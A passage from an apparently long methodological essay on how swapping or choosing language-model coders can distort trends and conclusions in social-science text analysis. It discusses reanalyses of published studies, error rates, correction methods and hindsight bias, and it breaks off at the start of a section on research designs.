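Small updates within a generation generally caused fewer regressions than a move to a new generation. Most updates caused more regressions with the question-based prompt than with the direct prompt. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with 3.5 Flash caused regressions in 4.8 percent of passages with the direct prompt and 11.5 percent with the question-based prompt.

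Run-to-run variance explains little of this. Three runs of each Gemini model on the first collection gave accuracy scores with a standard deviation below 0.1 points. Individual grades can change while accuracy stays the same, so a small part of the 2.3 percent may still be noise.

To find out why grades changed, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash versions, and they checked 50 of its explanations by hand. With the direct prompt, the most common fault was fixating on a single keyword or detail, which caused 31 percent of regressions. With the question-based prompt, an overly strict threshold caused a third of regressions, and in 18 percent the final score contradicted the model's own reasoning. Strictness matters most for a trend because it shifts many borderline documents in the same direction. Another 14 percent of the question-based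 prompt's regressions came from giving too much credit to passing mentions, which would offset part of that shift.

Groups would benefit from predicting which documents a new model will get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that predict such errors in five updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions, solved mathematics problems and wrote code. The signals tested included each model's confidence in its answer and the distance between the old and new models' probabilities.

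No single signal worked best on every type of task. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, which resemble yes/no coding most closely. Measures of how far the probabilities had moved added the most on harder mathematics and on code. The old model's low confidence identified only some of the answers that later went wrong, and combining signals rarely beat the best single one.

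Even the best signal depends on information that a research group usually lacks. Among broad-knowledge questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence ranked an answer it got wrong as riskier than one it got right 82 to 85 percent of the time. When Sheng and Lu did not limit the test to those questions, the figure fell to between 59 and 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. A group has no gold labels for most of its archive, so it cannot limit its checks to labels that were originally correct. If it checked only the documents on which the models seemed unsure, it would miss many of the labels that became wrong.

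### Equal accuracy and unequal shares

Cheng and colleagues propose a formal test for replacing a model that may be retired. It compares how often the old and new models match human labels on the same documents. If the difference is not statistically detectable, the new model counts as an adequate substitute. In each of their tasks where the best model was closed, at least one open-weight model passed.

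The test is fairly easy to pass with the 100 to 200 documents that they consider typically sufficient. Suppose a group tests both models on 150 documents, and on 15 of them one model is right and the other is wrong. The difference in accuracy then has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the test would usually miss a real gap of four points.

A larger test would settle whether the two models are equally accurate, but not whether they produce the same yearly share. The next table compares the old coder from the invented series with two possible replacements on the same 1,000 documents, 200 of which contain a binding obligation.

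| | Old coder | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations found, of 200 | 160 | 190 | 160 |
| False alarms, of 800 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Total errors | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Labels that differ from the old coder's | – | 60 | 120 |
| Alpha with the old coder | – | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Coded share | 20% | 26% | 20% |

Replacement A marks every document that the old coder marked and 60 more, half of which contain an obligation. Its alpha with the old coder is above the satisfactory level of 0.8, but it adds six points to the series. Replacement B disagrees with the old coder on twice as many documents, but it drops 60 yeses and adds 60 others, so the share of documents marked yes stays the same. A and B are equally accurate, so a group could not choose between them by accuracy, and choosing by alpha would wrongly favor A, which shifts the series.

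Replacing the model cannot shift a category's share by more than the percentage of texts that the old and new models label differently. This limit is reassuring only when that percentage is very small. Pairs of models tested by Nakamura and colleagues disagreed on 12 to 15 percent of texts, which would allow a shift much larger than most of the changes that researchers study.

Real models differ in the way that A differs from the old coder. In the tweet task, the decoder that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ranked best mislabelled 47 percent of uncivil tweets and 16 percent of civil ones. Gemma 4, which ranked fourth, caught more of the uncivil tweets but wrongly marked more civil ones as uncivil. Switching from the first model to the second partway through a series would make politicians appear to become ruder even if their tweets had stayed the same, and the difference could affect any regression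 that used the labels. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, warns that F1 and kappa can hide this kind of shift, and also reports the gap between the coded shares.

Two coders that report equal shares in one year may report different shares in the next. Suppose a third replacement finds 180 of the 200 obligations and raises 20 false alarms. Like the old coder, it reports 20 percent, but it makes half as many errors. If the true share later rises to 40 percent, the old coder would report 35 percent and the replacement 37.5. The swap would then add 2.5 points to the published rise, even though the two coders' shares matched when the group compared them.

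## Published studies recoded with other models

Two models can produce different yearly shares without changing a study's conclusions. Several teams have tested how often the conclusions do change by recoding a published study's documents with language models and rerunning its statistics on the new labels. Only the coder changes, so it accounts for any difference in the result.

### 2,361 comparisons between groups

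Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, took 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies. The tasks include judging whether sentences in British party manifestos are economically left-wing or right-wing and identifying the targets of hate speech. Eighteen models, from a Llama model with one billion parameters to GPT-4o, coded the texts at temperature 0 with five to seven prompts per task, producing about 13 million labels.

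Baumann and colleagues then wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a category is more common in one of two groups of a task's texts. For example, Conservative manifestos might contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. About half of the groupings are based on information that came with the texts, such as the author's party or gender, and the rest on keywords, such as whether a tweet contains "Trump". For each hypothesis, the team ran a logistic regression on the gold labels and another on each coder's labels, and checked whether each showed a significant difference at the 5 percent level.

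If the two groups are the policy documents of two years, the coder's labels can mislead in four ways:

- A *false positive* (Type I error) is a significant difference between the years that the gold labels do not show.
- A *false negative* (Type II error) is a significant difference in the gold labels that the coder's labels do not show.
- A *wrong sign* (Type S error) is a significant rise where the gold labels show a significant fall, or the reverse.
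- An *exaggerated effect* (Type M error) is significant and has the right sign but is the wrong size. Baumann and colleagues also count effects that are too small.

Their overall risk measure averages the false positive rate among hypotheses without a significant difference in the gold labels and the combined rate of false negatives and wrong signs among hypotheses with one. The two groups therefore get equal weight.

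| Coder | False positives | False negatives | Wrong sign | Overall risk | Average error in effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| Labels assigned at random | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% | – |

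Even the best model reached a wrong conclusion in almost one case in three. Larger models missed fewer real differences and reversed fewer signs, but they reported false differences about as often as the smallest model did. Random labels caused few false positives because random errors rarely line up with the groups being compared. The models' false positives therefore come mostly from errors that differ between the groups, and the same kind of error produces false trends with a fixed coder.

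The risk varied widely by task, from 5 percent for detecting humour to more than 65 percent for some models on tasks about ideology and framing. Even with an F1 score of 0.93, some combinations of model and prompt had a risk of 50 percent on one task based on essays.

Baumann and colleagues found no significant relationship between the risk and how well the human coders had agreed. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because they had removed texts on which the coders disagreed, and most of the remaining tasks had an alpha of exactly 1. Removing those texts also made the coding easier than in a real archive, where the models may do worse.

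### Borderline results and chosen results

The risk was highest for borderline results. When the gold labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the coder's labels produced a false positive almost 70 percent of the time. Some of these false positives are unavoidable. If the group finds obligations in 200 of 1,000 documents in one year and 235 of 1,000 in the next, the p-value is 0.058. If the coder marks two more documents in the second year, the p-value falls to 0.045, and the comparison counts as a false positive although the counts have barely changed. A second team of careful human coders would also often get a p-value below 0.05 in such cases.

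Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that a gold-label p-value above 0.05 does not prove that the groups are the same, but they report that their risk estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the gold-label results. Errors were common even far from the threshold, so a very small p-value from a coder's labels does not guarantee a real difference.

Researchers who try several coders can choose among the results, intentionally or not. Baumann and colleagues found that at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses that had none in the gold labels. For 68.3 percent of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination reversed the difference. Some errors were to be expected with 90 to 126 combinations per hypothesis, but Baumann and colleagues could still produce a false positive for 69.7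 percent of the hypotheses using only the seven best models. A group that revises its prompt until the expected trend appears is choosing among results in the same way. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

The team also ran a regression to find out what predicts a wrong conclusion. It explained only 15 percent of the total variation, and a prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained part. Prompt wording could still matter, because the regression holds F1 constant and so leaves out any effect a prompt has by making the labels more accurate. Those two features also don't capture paraphrases or changes of format.

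### What a few hundred gold labels can do

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 methods for reducing wrong conclusions, using between 25 and 1,000 gold labels. The methods differ in which texts people label, how the analysis uses the gold labels, and how the researcher chooses the model.

Replacing some of the model's labels with gold labels, without any statistical correction, still left a false positive rate of 30 to 38 percent. Analysing 100 gold labels alone lowered the rate to about 10 percent. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which uses a random sample of gold labels to correct the model's labels, also greatly reduced false positives. In confidence-driven inference, people label more of the texts that the model probably got wrong, and the analysis adjusts for this uneven selection. This method brought the rate down to the intended 5 percent with 100 gold labels. Both correction methods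 missed many more real differences than replacing labels without correction did, with miss rates up to 60 percentage points higher.

A method that rarely finds anything will also have a low false positive rate. In the invented series, 100 gold labels would mean 50 documents per year, and a significance test on them would detect a rise in the true share from 20 to 26 percent only about one time in ten. With 1,000 gold labels, or 500 documents per year, it would detect the rise about six times in ten. Overall, Baumann and colleagues found that 1,000 gold labels alone had the lowest risk of any method, at about 20 percent.

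That ranking may not hold for large archives. None of the 37 tasks used more than 10,000 texts, so 1,000 gold labels covered at least a tenth of each collection. The advantage of coding every text by machine is greater when people can label only one document in a thousand.

Choosing the model that did best on the gold labels lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. Which texts people labelled made little difference.

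### Russian news and school essays

Models with similar scores on public tests can still disagree on many questions, so choosing among them may not avoid the problems that Baumann and colleagues found in mostly open-weight models with a wide range of abilities. Yang and Wang compared models' answers on two public tests, one with 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects and the other with 448 expert-level science questions. Models that each got more than 60 percent right gave different answers to 16 to 38 percent of the questions on the first test and 17 to 32 percent on the second.

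Yang and Wang recoded two published studies with eight models each. They ran the models on their own hardware and always took the most probable token, so run-to-run variance should explain little of what they found.

One of the studies, by Rozenas and Stukal, found that Russia's largest state television network credited Russian officials with good economic news more often than it blamed them for bad economic news. Crowd workers had coded whether each news item attributed events to officials, and the probability of such an attribution was about 0.24 higher for good news than for bad. When models did the coding instead, some, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, also gave a positive and significant difference. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave a negative difference, which would mean that the network was more likely to link officials with bad news than with good.

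Gemma 3 and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the items, about as often as gpt-oss-120B would disagree with coin tosses on a yes/no question. Yang and Wang conclude that the models interpreted the task in systematically different ways, which is more plausible than many unrelated errors. A clearer codebook might have reduced the disagreement. The result doesn't show which interpretation is right, because the benchmark is itself an interpretation of the same items by crowd workers.

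The other study was a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 US schools. Trained people had scored the pupils' essays, and the programme raised the scores on social studies essays by an effect size of 0.44. The improvement was also significant when any of the eight models scored the essays, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 (Olmo 3 7B) to 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B). A school district would have concluded from any model's scores that the programme worked, but a comparison of its cost-effectiveness with another programme's would have depended on the model.

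Agreement with the human scores did not reliably indicate the size of the effect. The scores from gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.73, but Gemma 3, with a correlation of 0.65, gave a larger effect. If a model's scores were the human scores plus random noise, the effect in standard deviations should shrink in proportion to the correlation, to about 0.32 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.29 for Gemma 3. Gemma 3's estimate is above 0.29, so its differences from the human scores were probably not the same for pupils who took the programme and those who did not.

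### Party and year as predictors

The models in these two reanalyses were mostly from 2024 and 2025. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, and reran regressions on three datasets that people had coded in full. For each dataset, they compared the result from the gold labels with the results from ten combinations of model and prompt.

The first dataset was used to compare how often Republican and Democratic members of the US Congress write uncivil tweets, controlling for chamber and gender. With gold labels, the coefficient for Republicans was negative, meaning that their tweets were less often uncivil. All ten combinations gave a positive coefficient, and eight were statistically significant. A researcher who used any of them, or who checked one against the other nine, would have reported the opposite of what the human coders found.

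The errors were related to party. The smaller GPT-5.5 model, given no examples, mislabelled 48 percent of the tweets, and its errors were concentrated on the party variable. One Mistral configuration overstated the coefficient by 0.232 (about 23 percentage points). RoBERTa, the smaller model that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera trained on gold labels, closely matched the benchmark. However, the same human coders produced both its training labels and the benchmark, so it would also reproduce any bias they had towards one party.

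Such an error can create a trend even if the coder never changes, as in the archive that shifted from strategy papers to guidance notes. If the share of tweets written by Republicans rose from 40 to 60 percent while members of each party stayed as civil as before, a 23-point overstatement of Republican incivility relative to Democratic incivility would raise the share of tweets coded as uncivil by about 4.6 points.

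The regression on the second dataset tested for a trend over time. The outcome was whether an article conveys a political threat, and the main predictor was the year, so its coefficient shows how much the share of such articles changed per century. It also controlled for whether the article was about foreign affairs and whether it appeared in wartime.

| Coder | Slope over time compared with gold labels |
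|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with examples | Nearly the same |
| RoBERTa, trained on gold labels | Slightly steeper, but within the gold labels' margin of error |
| Mistral and Llama | Too steep |
| Smaller GPT-5.5 model, with examples | Too shallow |

A group that used GPT-5.5 would have reported the right trend, but possibly by luck. Even the best of the text-generating models missed 54 percent of the articles that people had labelled "yes". A coder that missed that share every year would show less than half of the real slope. Unless the real slope was too small for this to be visible, GPT-5.5's errors must have changed over the years in a way that made up for the cases it missed, and they might not do so in the next decade's articles.

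Timoneda and Vallejo Vera chose the year as their main predictor because it was an intermediate case. The models' errors were more strongly related to the year than to whether an article was foreign, but less strongly than to whether it appeared in wartime. War years cluster, so a coder that behaves differently in wartime can also produce bumps in a series with no long-run slope.

The third dataset contains political advertisements and was used to test whether incumbents run more attack ads. Every model coded the ads fairly well, and the best ones gave nearly the same coefficient as the gold labels, while others overstated it. The contrast with the tweets suggests that conclusions are safer when several models do well on every category, though a researcher needs gold labels to check whether they do. DSL moved the estimates back towards the benchmark in all three datasets, but the margins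 of error were much wider when people had labelled only 10 or 20 percent of the texts.

### Fourteen political science papers

These studies were hand-picked. Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu made a broader selection for *Data Annotation with Large Language Models* (2025), using 15 models to recode the data of 14 papers from leading political science journals. In a summary of the findings, Yang (2025) writes that the models agreed poorly with the original labels and only moderately with one another, and that the new labels often changed the original conclusions.

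According to reading notes on the study, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 between the models and the original labels, and from 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models. Agreement was higher when the text contained explicit evidence for the label than when the coder had to infer something. Models with at least 12 billion parameters were more reliable, and adding examples to the prompt helped only a little.

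The models' labels changed the original conclusion in 37 percent of cases. In a companion note, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, a conclusion counts as changed if the estimate's sign or statistical significance changed. The standard deviation of the estimates across models was 1.9 times their mean. If the estimates were normally distributed, about 30 percent would have the opposite sign to the mean.

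The 37 percent measures disagreement with the published result, which may be wrong. The original labels came from people or older machine-learning models. Few codebooks are published, so when Nakamura and colleagues recoded a similar set of studies, they had to base their codebooks on the articles' descriptions. New human coders working from such descriptions would presumably have changed some of the conclusions too, so the figure does not measure how often models make mistakes.

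In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) had research assistants and language models recode messages between participants in three published economics experiments. The models' labels differed from the assistants' labels no more than the assistants' differed from the original ones, and the models' labels largely reproduced the original qualitative results. Three experiments are a small sample, but the result shows that recoding with a model doesn't always undermine a finding.

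Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) recoded an earlier study's data for five concepts, including incivility and ideology, using four models with five prompts each. The F1 scores were adequate, but the models' coding produced different shares from the human coding and led to substantively different results in the later analysis. Differences in F1 did not explain how biased each coder was.

### From groups of texts to published trends

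None of these results gives the proportion of published trends that are wrong. One reason is that journals are more likely to publish significant trends, so false negatives, which made up most of the models' errors in Baumann and colleagues' study, mostly stay out of the literature. The proportion of significant findings that are wrong depends on what share of the tested hypotheses were true. The table applies GPT-4o's error rates from that study to three possible shares.

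| Share of tested hypotheses that are true | Share of significant findings that are false positives or have the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 80% | 15% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 20% | 63% |

Nobody knows which row describes research on trends. Baumann and colleagues created about half of their hypotheses by splitting texts on keywords, so their hypotheses are also not typical of published ones.

The other reason is that most of these reanalyses compare groups of texts, not years. In each run, a single coder labels both groups, as in a one-pass series, so the comparison goes wrong only if the coder's errors differ between the groups. Texts from different parties or with different keywords often differ in topic and style, which is why the models' errors differed so much between them. Texts from different years may differ less than that over a decade and more over a century. The threat data show that errors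 can vary with the year enough to make a slope too steep or too shallow, but they are only one dataset.

The reanalyses are even less like a wave-by-wave series in which the model changes. If a new coder marks six percentage points more documents in every group, a comparison between groups that it coded itself hardly changes, but in a series that switches to that coder partway through, the six points become part of the trend. The error rates in these studies therefore probably understate the risk for a series that has changed coders without recoding its earlier years.

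## Trends reported from datasets coded by language models

The Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use the Claude models, changed coders between waves. Three other published series, which track an English verb, politicians' tweets and German parliamentary debates, each used the same coder for every year, so a model swap cannot explain their trends. Their main risk is that the coder's errors depend on the age of the text.

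### Claude conversations, release by release

For each release of the Index, Anthropic samples conversations, and a Claude model reads the transcripts and answers fixed questions about them. Each conversation therefore involves two models, one that talked with the user and one that classified the transcript. Giving users a newer model may change the conversations themselves. Replacing the classifying model can change the figures even if the conversations stay the same.

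One question is about how the user and Claude work together. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. Anthropic counts these conversations as automation, along with those in which the user hands over a task and gives feedback as needed. It counts conversations as augmentation when the user is learning, asking for comments on their own work, or working through a task with Claude.

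| Share of Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| All automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| All augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |

In its report on the November sample, Anthropic (2026) suggests that new product features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have led people to collaborate with Claude more. It concludes that the underlying trend is still toward automation, but slower than it appeared from the August figures.

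Anthropic says in a footnote that Sonnet 4.5 classified the November conversations, while Sonnet 4 classified those in the previous release. It says that different models can classify conversations differently, but that these effects "tend to be modest". Anthropic gives no number, and even an effect of two or three points would be a large part of a seven-point fall.

The January 2025 figures probably came from a third model, since Anthropic first published them before it released Sonnet 4. If so, the rise and the fall each coincide with a change of model. Sonnet 4 might have applied the "directive" label more freely than the models before and after it, which would produce the same rise and fall even if people's use of Claude had not changed.

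Anthropic describes the November shift as broad-based across occupations. A product change could cause a broad shift, but so could a new coder, since it reads the conversations from every occupation. With a million conversations, chance moves a 32 percent share by only about 0.05 percentage points, but a large sample doesn't reduce a coder effect. Anthropic's chapter on changes since the previous release compares the published shares and gives no August figure recoded by Sonnet 4.5. If Anthropic still had the August conversations, recoding even a few thousand of them would have shown how much of the fall came from the coder.

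Other trends in the same report don't have this problem. Anthropic found that use of Claude became more even across US states. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, fell from 0.37 to 0.32 in three months. It is calculated from counts of conversations by location, so replacing the classifying model cannot affect it, though sampling noise can.

Anthropic also changed the sampling for the June 2026 release. Earlier releases each drew on a seven-day sample, while the new one samples some conversations every day. A single week can be misleading. In the daily data, tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Similarly, a difference between one week in August and one in November could reflect the school calendar. The June release also added a classifier for what each conversation produced and combined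 chat with Cowork, a newer product for longer tasks. Each of these changes makes it harder to extend the old series.

The main text of the June report gives details about the models that served users. Opus models, for example, handled 54 percent of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. The main text does not name the model that classified the conversations, although its identity matters more for comparing releases.

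Anthropic checked the classifiers it introduced in January 2026 against a human researcher's judgments on a small set of transcripts, and describes them as directionally accurate. That is enough to support large contrasts, such as the finding that requests about software take about 14 years of education to understand while requests about everyday life take about 9. The check is too coarse to support a change of a few points between releases with different coders.

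### The verb "consider" over two centuries

English speakers can say "consider him intelligent", "consider him to be intelligent" or "consider him as intelligent". Usage guides suggest that the form with "as" is becoming less common. Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2026) tested this in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, using American texts from the 1820s to the 2010s. A dated snapshot of GPT-5 processed 99,406 lines containing the verb "consider", identified the 44,527 in which the verb introduces a judgment, and sorted those by form. The work took less than 60 hours and cost about $104.

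In the 1820s, the form with "as" was about as common as the form with no linking word. The "as" form has since become marginal everywhere except in academic prose. The form with "to be" grew in academic prose from under 3 percent to between 15 and 18 percent.

Morin and Marttinen Larsson checked GPT-5's coding on random lines from every combination of decade and genre, 1,454 for the first step and 1,428 for the second. GPT-5 was wrong on 14 lines in the first step and 12 in the second, and the errors did not cluster in any period. Correcting the errors in the second sample would change the overall share of any form by at most 0.11 points.

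That figure pools all twenty decades, while a trend depends on the errors in each one. The second sample averages about 71 lines per decade. If a decade had no errors in 71 lines, its true error rate could still be as high as about 4 percent. Errors at that rate might create a false difference of two or three points between neighbouring decades, but they could not account for the long decline of "as", which was far larger.

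The coding task also suits a language model well. The word "as" is either there or not, and the model classified all 246 "as" lines in the second sample correctly. The answer doesn't depend on a speaker's hidden intentions or on events after the text was written. Many variables in political research are harder to code.

### Incivility in politicians' tweets

*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2026) covers about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries from May 2017 to March 2022. A dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 scored each tweet from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil) in a single run at temperature 0. Tweets scoring 2 or 3, which include direct insults and accusations of lying, count as severely uncivil. Their share rose from about 2.7 percent in 2017 to about 5.8 percent in 2021–2022.

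Four people scored 1,195 of the tweets without seeing the model's scores. The sample deliberately contained many borderline cases. GPT-4.1 found 65 percent of the tweets that people judged severely uncivil, and people agreed with 84 percent of its severe labels. Törnberg and Chueri argue that these errors make their estimates conservative as long as the error rates do not vary much by party, country or time. They checked for differences by language, country and party family, and found that the model tended to miss severe tweets by radical-right politicians more than to wrongly mark their tweets as severe. They did not report accuracy by year, which matters most for the trend.

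By a rough calculation, false alarms alone could explain the whole rise only if they made up more than half of the tweets marked as severe in 2021–2022, compared with 16 percent in the checked sample. Missed cases alone could explain it only if the model found more than twice as large a share of the severe tweets at the end of the period as at the beginning. Either change seems unlikely over five years, but a smaller drift could still explain part of the rise. For example, if the model's sensitivity increased from 60 to 70 percent while the true share of severe tweets stayed flat, the coded share would rise from 2.7 to about 3.2 percent, about a seventh of the reported change.

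Törnberg and Chueri also refitted their statistical model using two other coders, an open classifier they trained themselves and Perspective, an online service that scores text for toxicity. The table shows how much the odds of severe incivility (for Perspective, the odds corresponding to average toxicity) changed per standard deviation of time, roughly 17 months.

| Coder | Share of tweets marked severe | Change in odds per standard deviation of time | 95% interval |
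|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.1% | +15% | +8% to +21% |
| Open classifier | 8.0% | +9% | +4% to +15% |
| Perspective | – | 0% | −3% to +3% |

With the open classifier, the trend remains but is only about 60 percent as steep. Törnberg and Chueri trained the classifier first on GPT-4.1's labels for a tenth of the tweets, then on 1,695 tweets scored by people. It is therefore not an independent check, because it could have learned any tendency of GPT-4.1 to treat recent tweets differently. The refit mainly shows that other researchers can rerun the analysis with a model that no company can withdraw.

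Perspective is more independent, and it shows no trend. Törnberg and Chueri discount this result because Perspective's owners have retrained it several times without disclosing the changes, and because it handles some languages poorly. The language problem is a good reason for doubt, since many of the tweets are not in English. Retraining could distort the trend only if different versions scored tweets from different years. Perspective also measures average toxicity, which can stay flat even if the small number of very hostile tweets doubles. Its result is therefore weak evidence against the rise.

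The study attributes about 87 percent of the rise to party families becoming more uncivil, and most of the rest to already uncivil families tweeting more. This calculation can't rule out that some of the rise came from GPT-4.1's coding. If the model were more likely to mark recent tweets as severe, every family's measured rate would rise, and the increase would be counted as a change in the politicians' behaviour.

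### German debates on migration since 1867

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* examines a much more difficult variable. The researchers collected 63,000 sentences mentioning migrants from parliamentary records between 1867 and 2025, with the surrounding sentences. Coders decided whether each speaker expressed solidarity with migrants, anti-solidarity, a mixture or neither, and on what grounds. For example, *compassionate* solidarity appeals to people's need, while *group-based* solidarity appeals to their membership in the community.

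Three open-weight models coded the passages, and each label's score was the share of models that chose it. Student assistants labelled 2,184 passages spread across the decades. The researchers used the students' labels to correct the shares through design-based supervised learning (DSL).

To test the correction, they hid about four fifths of the human labels, leaving around 31 per decade, and compared the resulting shares with those from all the human labels. They repeated this with 300 random samples. The table gives the typical error in a decade's share (the root mean squared error).

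| Category | Three models, uncorrected | Three models, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four broad categories | 7.7 points | 4.2 points |
| Neither solidarity nor anti-solidarity | 12.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Average of the detailed categories | 8.6 points | 4.0 points |
| Group-based solidarity | 11.7 points | 5.5 points |
| Compassionate solidarity | 21.9 points | 7.3 points |

The comparison slightly favours the correction because the retained labels are also part of the benchmark, but the errors in the uncorrected shares are large. The models got the broad movements mostly right. For the four main categories, the correlation with the human trend was 0.88 before the correction and 0.90 after it, so both versions show roughly the same timing for the rises and falls in solidarity.

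The correction mattered much more for the grounds for solidarity. Without it, the models overstated group-based solidarity, which appeals to belonging, and understated compassionate solidarity, which appeals to need. One model, gpt-oss-120B, applied the group-based label to 32 percent of the passages that people had coded as compassionate. A historian using the raw labels would have concluded that German politicians expressed mainly group-based solidarity, although the human coders found that compassionate solidarity was more common.

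In the corrected estimates, anti-solidarity has exceeded solidarity since 2019, for the first time in the postwar period. The human labels show the same reversal. The researchers examined 479 anti-solidarity labels that the models had given to passages from 2015 onward and found that 11.3 percent were clear false alarms. Allowing for that error rate narrows the gap but does not close it.

In most of these false alarms, the speaker was criticising someone else's hostility to migrants and the model attributed that hostility to the speaker. These errors could increase along with real anti-solidarity. The right-wing party AfD entered parliament in 2017 and accounts for 53 percent of all anti-solidarity passages since 2009. As its speeches multiply, its opponents have more to quote and condemn, so the models have more chances to make this mistake. Two of the three models overstated anti-solidarity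 among the Greens and the Left, and the researchers report that the correction removed much of this bias.

### Why the age of a text matters

In the oldest German speeches, from 1867 to 1900, the models' most common error was finding no stance, which they did more often than the human coders. Speakers then often expressed solidarity through legal and constitutional argument, which is easy to mistake for a neutral description of the law. Without a correction, German politicians would appear increasingly willing to take sides on migration, partly because modern speakers state their positions more openly.

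Old texts are also difficult for people. Agreement among the student assistants (kappa) was 0.62 on the first batch of passages and 0.47 on the second, which added older speeches. The next table compares F1 scores, averaged over the four broad categories, on the original test set and on a later test set of speeches from the 1860s to the 1950s. The human score compares each coder with the consensus of the others.

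| Coder | Original test set | Older speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Human coders | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.70 | 0.57 |

By this measure, the models lost less accuracy than the human coders. Part of the drop may come from a different mix of categories in the two test sets, since rare categories strongly affect an average F1. The decline in human agreement still limits the correction, because DSL can only bring the models' shares closer to those of the human coders. The researchers chose not to interpret an apparent shift between 1890 and 1900, even after correction, because both the best model and the human coders were less reliable for those years.

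Inoshita, Sugeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the Automated Labeling Method for Taxonomic Nomenclature*, had GPT-4o mini sort 48,464 scientific names of spiders by what they refer to, such as the spider's appearance, a place or a person. Researchers had previously spent two years labelling the same names by hand. Trends over time in the model's labels closely matched those in the human labels for appearance, places and people. Agreement was lower for older names, particularly in the category for ecology and behaviour.

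The model's accuracy in the ecology category was 94.6 percent, but it found only 30 percent of the names that people had assigned to that category. Even counting the names it included wrongly, it assigned fewer than half as many as people did. For names that refer to mythology, music or other culture, its accuracy was 94.7 percent, and it assigned about one and a half times as many names as people did. When a coder's errors are this lopsided, its trend can match the human trend only if the errors stay in about the same proportion over time, and they did not for older names in the ecology category.

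### Coders that know what happened next

When a language model codes old documents, its training data includes later events. Suppose a model trained after 2020 codes whether government plans treat a global pandemic as a serious threat. Because its training data covers the pandemic, it may code a routine sentence in a 2018 plan as a warning. In a yearly series, this would make concern about pandemics seem to rise before it really did. The model might also rate plans more harshly if they turned out to be inadequate, which would have the opposite effect. The codebook cannot easily prevent either error, because the model may not separate what the document states from information in its training data.

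Creanga and Dinu suspected this kind of hindsight when their six models' scores for old weather quotations drifted toward warmth, though their experiment could not fully separate it from the difficulty of old language. They deleted explicit dates, but spelling, vocabulary and place names can still reveal a text's age.

Inoshita and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the year in which a scientist first described each spider and told it to take the year into account. In a test on 1,000 names, this raised accuracy in the culture category from 92.0 to 95.7 percent. However, the trend is plotted against the same year. The model may be more likely to code a name as a reference to films or pop music when the year is recent, and the trend would then partly reflect the model's assumptions about naming fashions. Better accuracy on individual names doesn't rule this out.

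Törnberg and Chueri gave GPT-4.1 no information about a tweet's author, party or country. They overstate the effect when they write that this prevents the model's expectations about a party from influencing its scores, because the tweets kept their hashtags and the account names they mentioned. An election campaign hashtag can reveal the year and often the party. Their instructions told the model to judge only how the author communicates and to ignore whether the claim is true, which should reduce the influence of later events. For example, a politician's later conviction for corruption should be less likely to make an earlier accusation against them seem more civil.

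Human coders also have hindsight. The students who labelled speeches from the 1920s knew how the Weimar Republic ended, and they may have found a remark about foreigners more menacing than its first audience did. If human coders and the model share this bias, correcting the model with human labels will not remove it. Labels made when the texts were new would avoid the problem, but few archives have them.

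Hindsight also complicates the usual remedy for a change of coder, which is to recode the whole archive with one new model. When a group codes each year's documents soon after they appear, the model's training data contains little or nothing about what happened next. Recoding removes the coder effect, but the new model's training data covers what followed the older documents and not what will follow the newest ones. This probably matters little for a variable such as whether a document contains a binding obligation, but for one such as whether a document takes a risk seriously, recoding could replace one false trend with another.

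## Designs that separate change in the documents from change in the coder

Suppose the policy group's old coder labelled the first year's documents, a new coder labelled the second year's, and the published share of documents with a binding obligation rose from 20 to 26 percent. At least three explanations would fit those figures.

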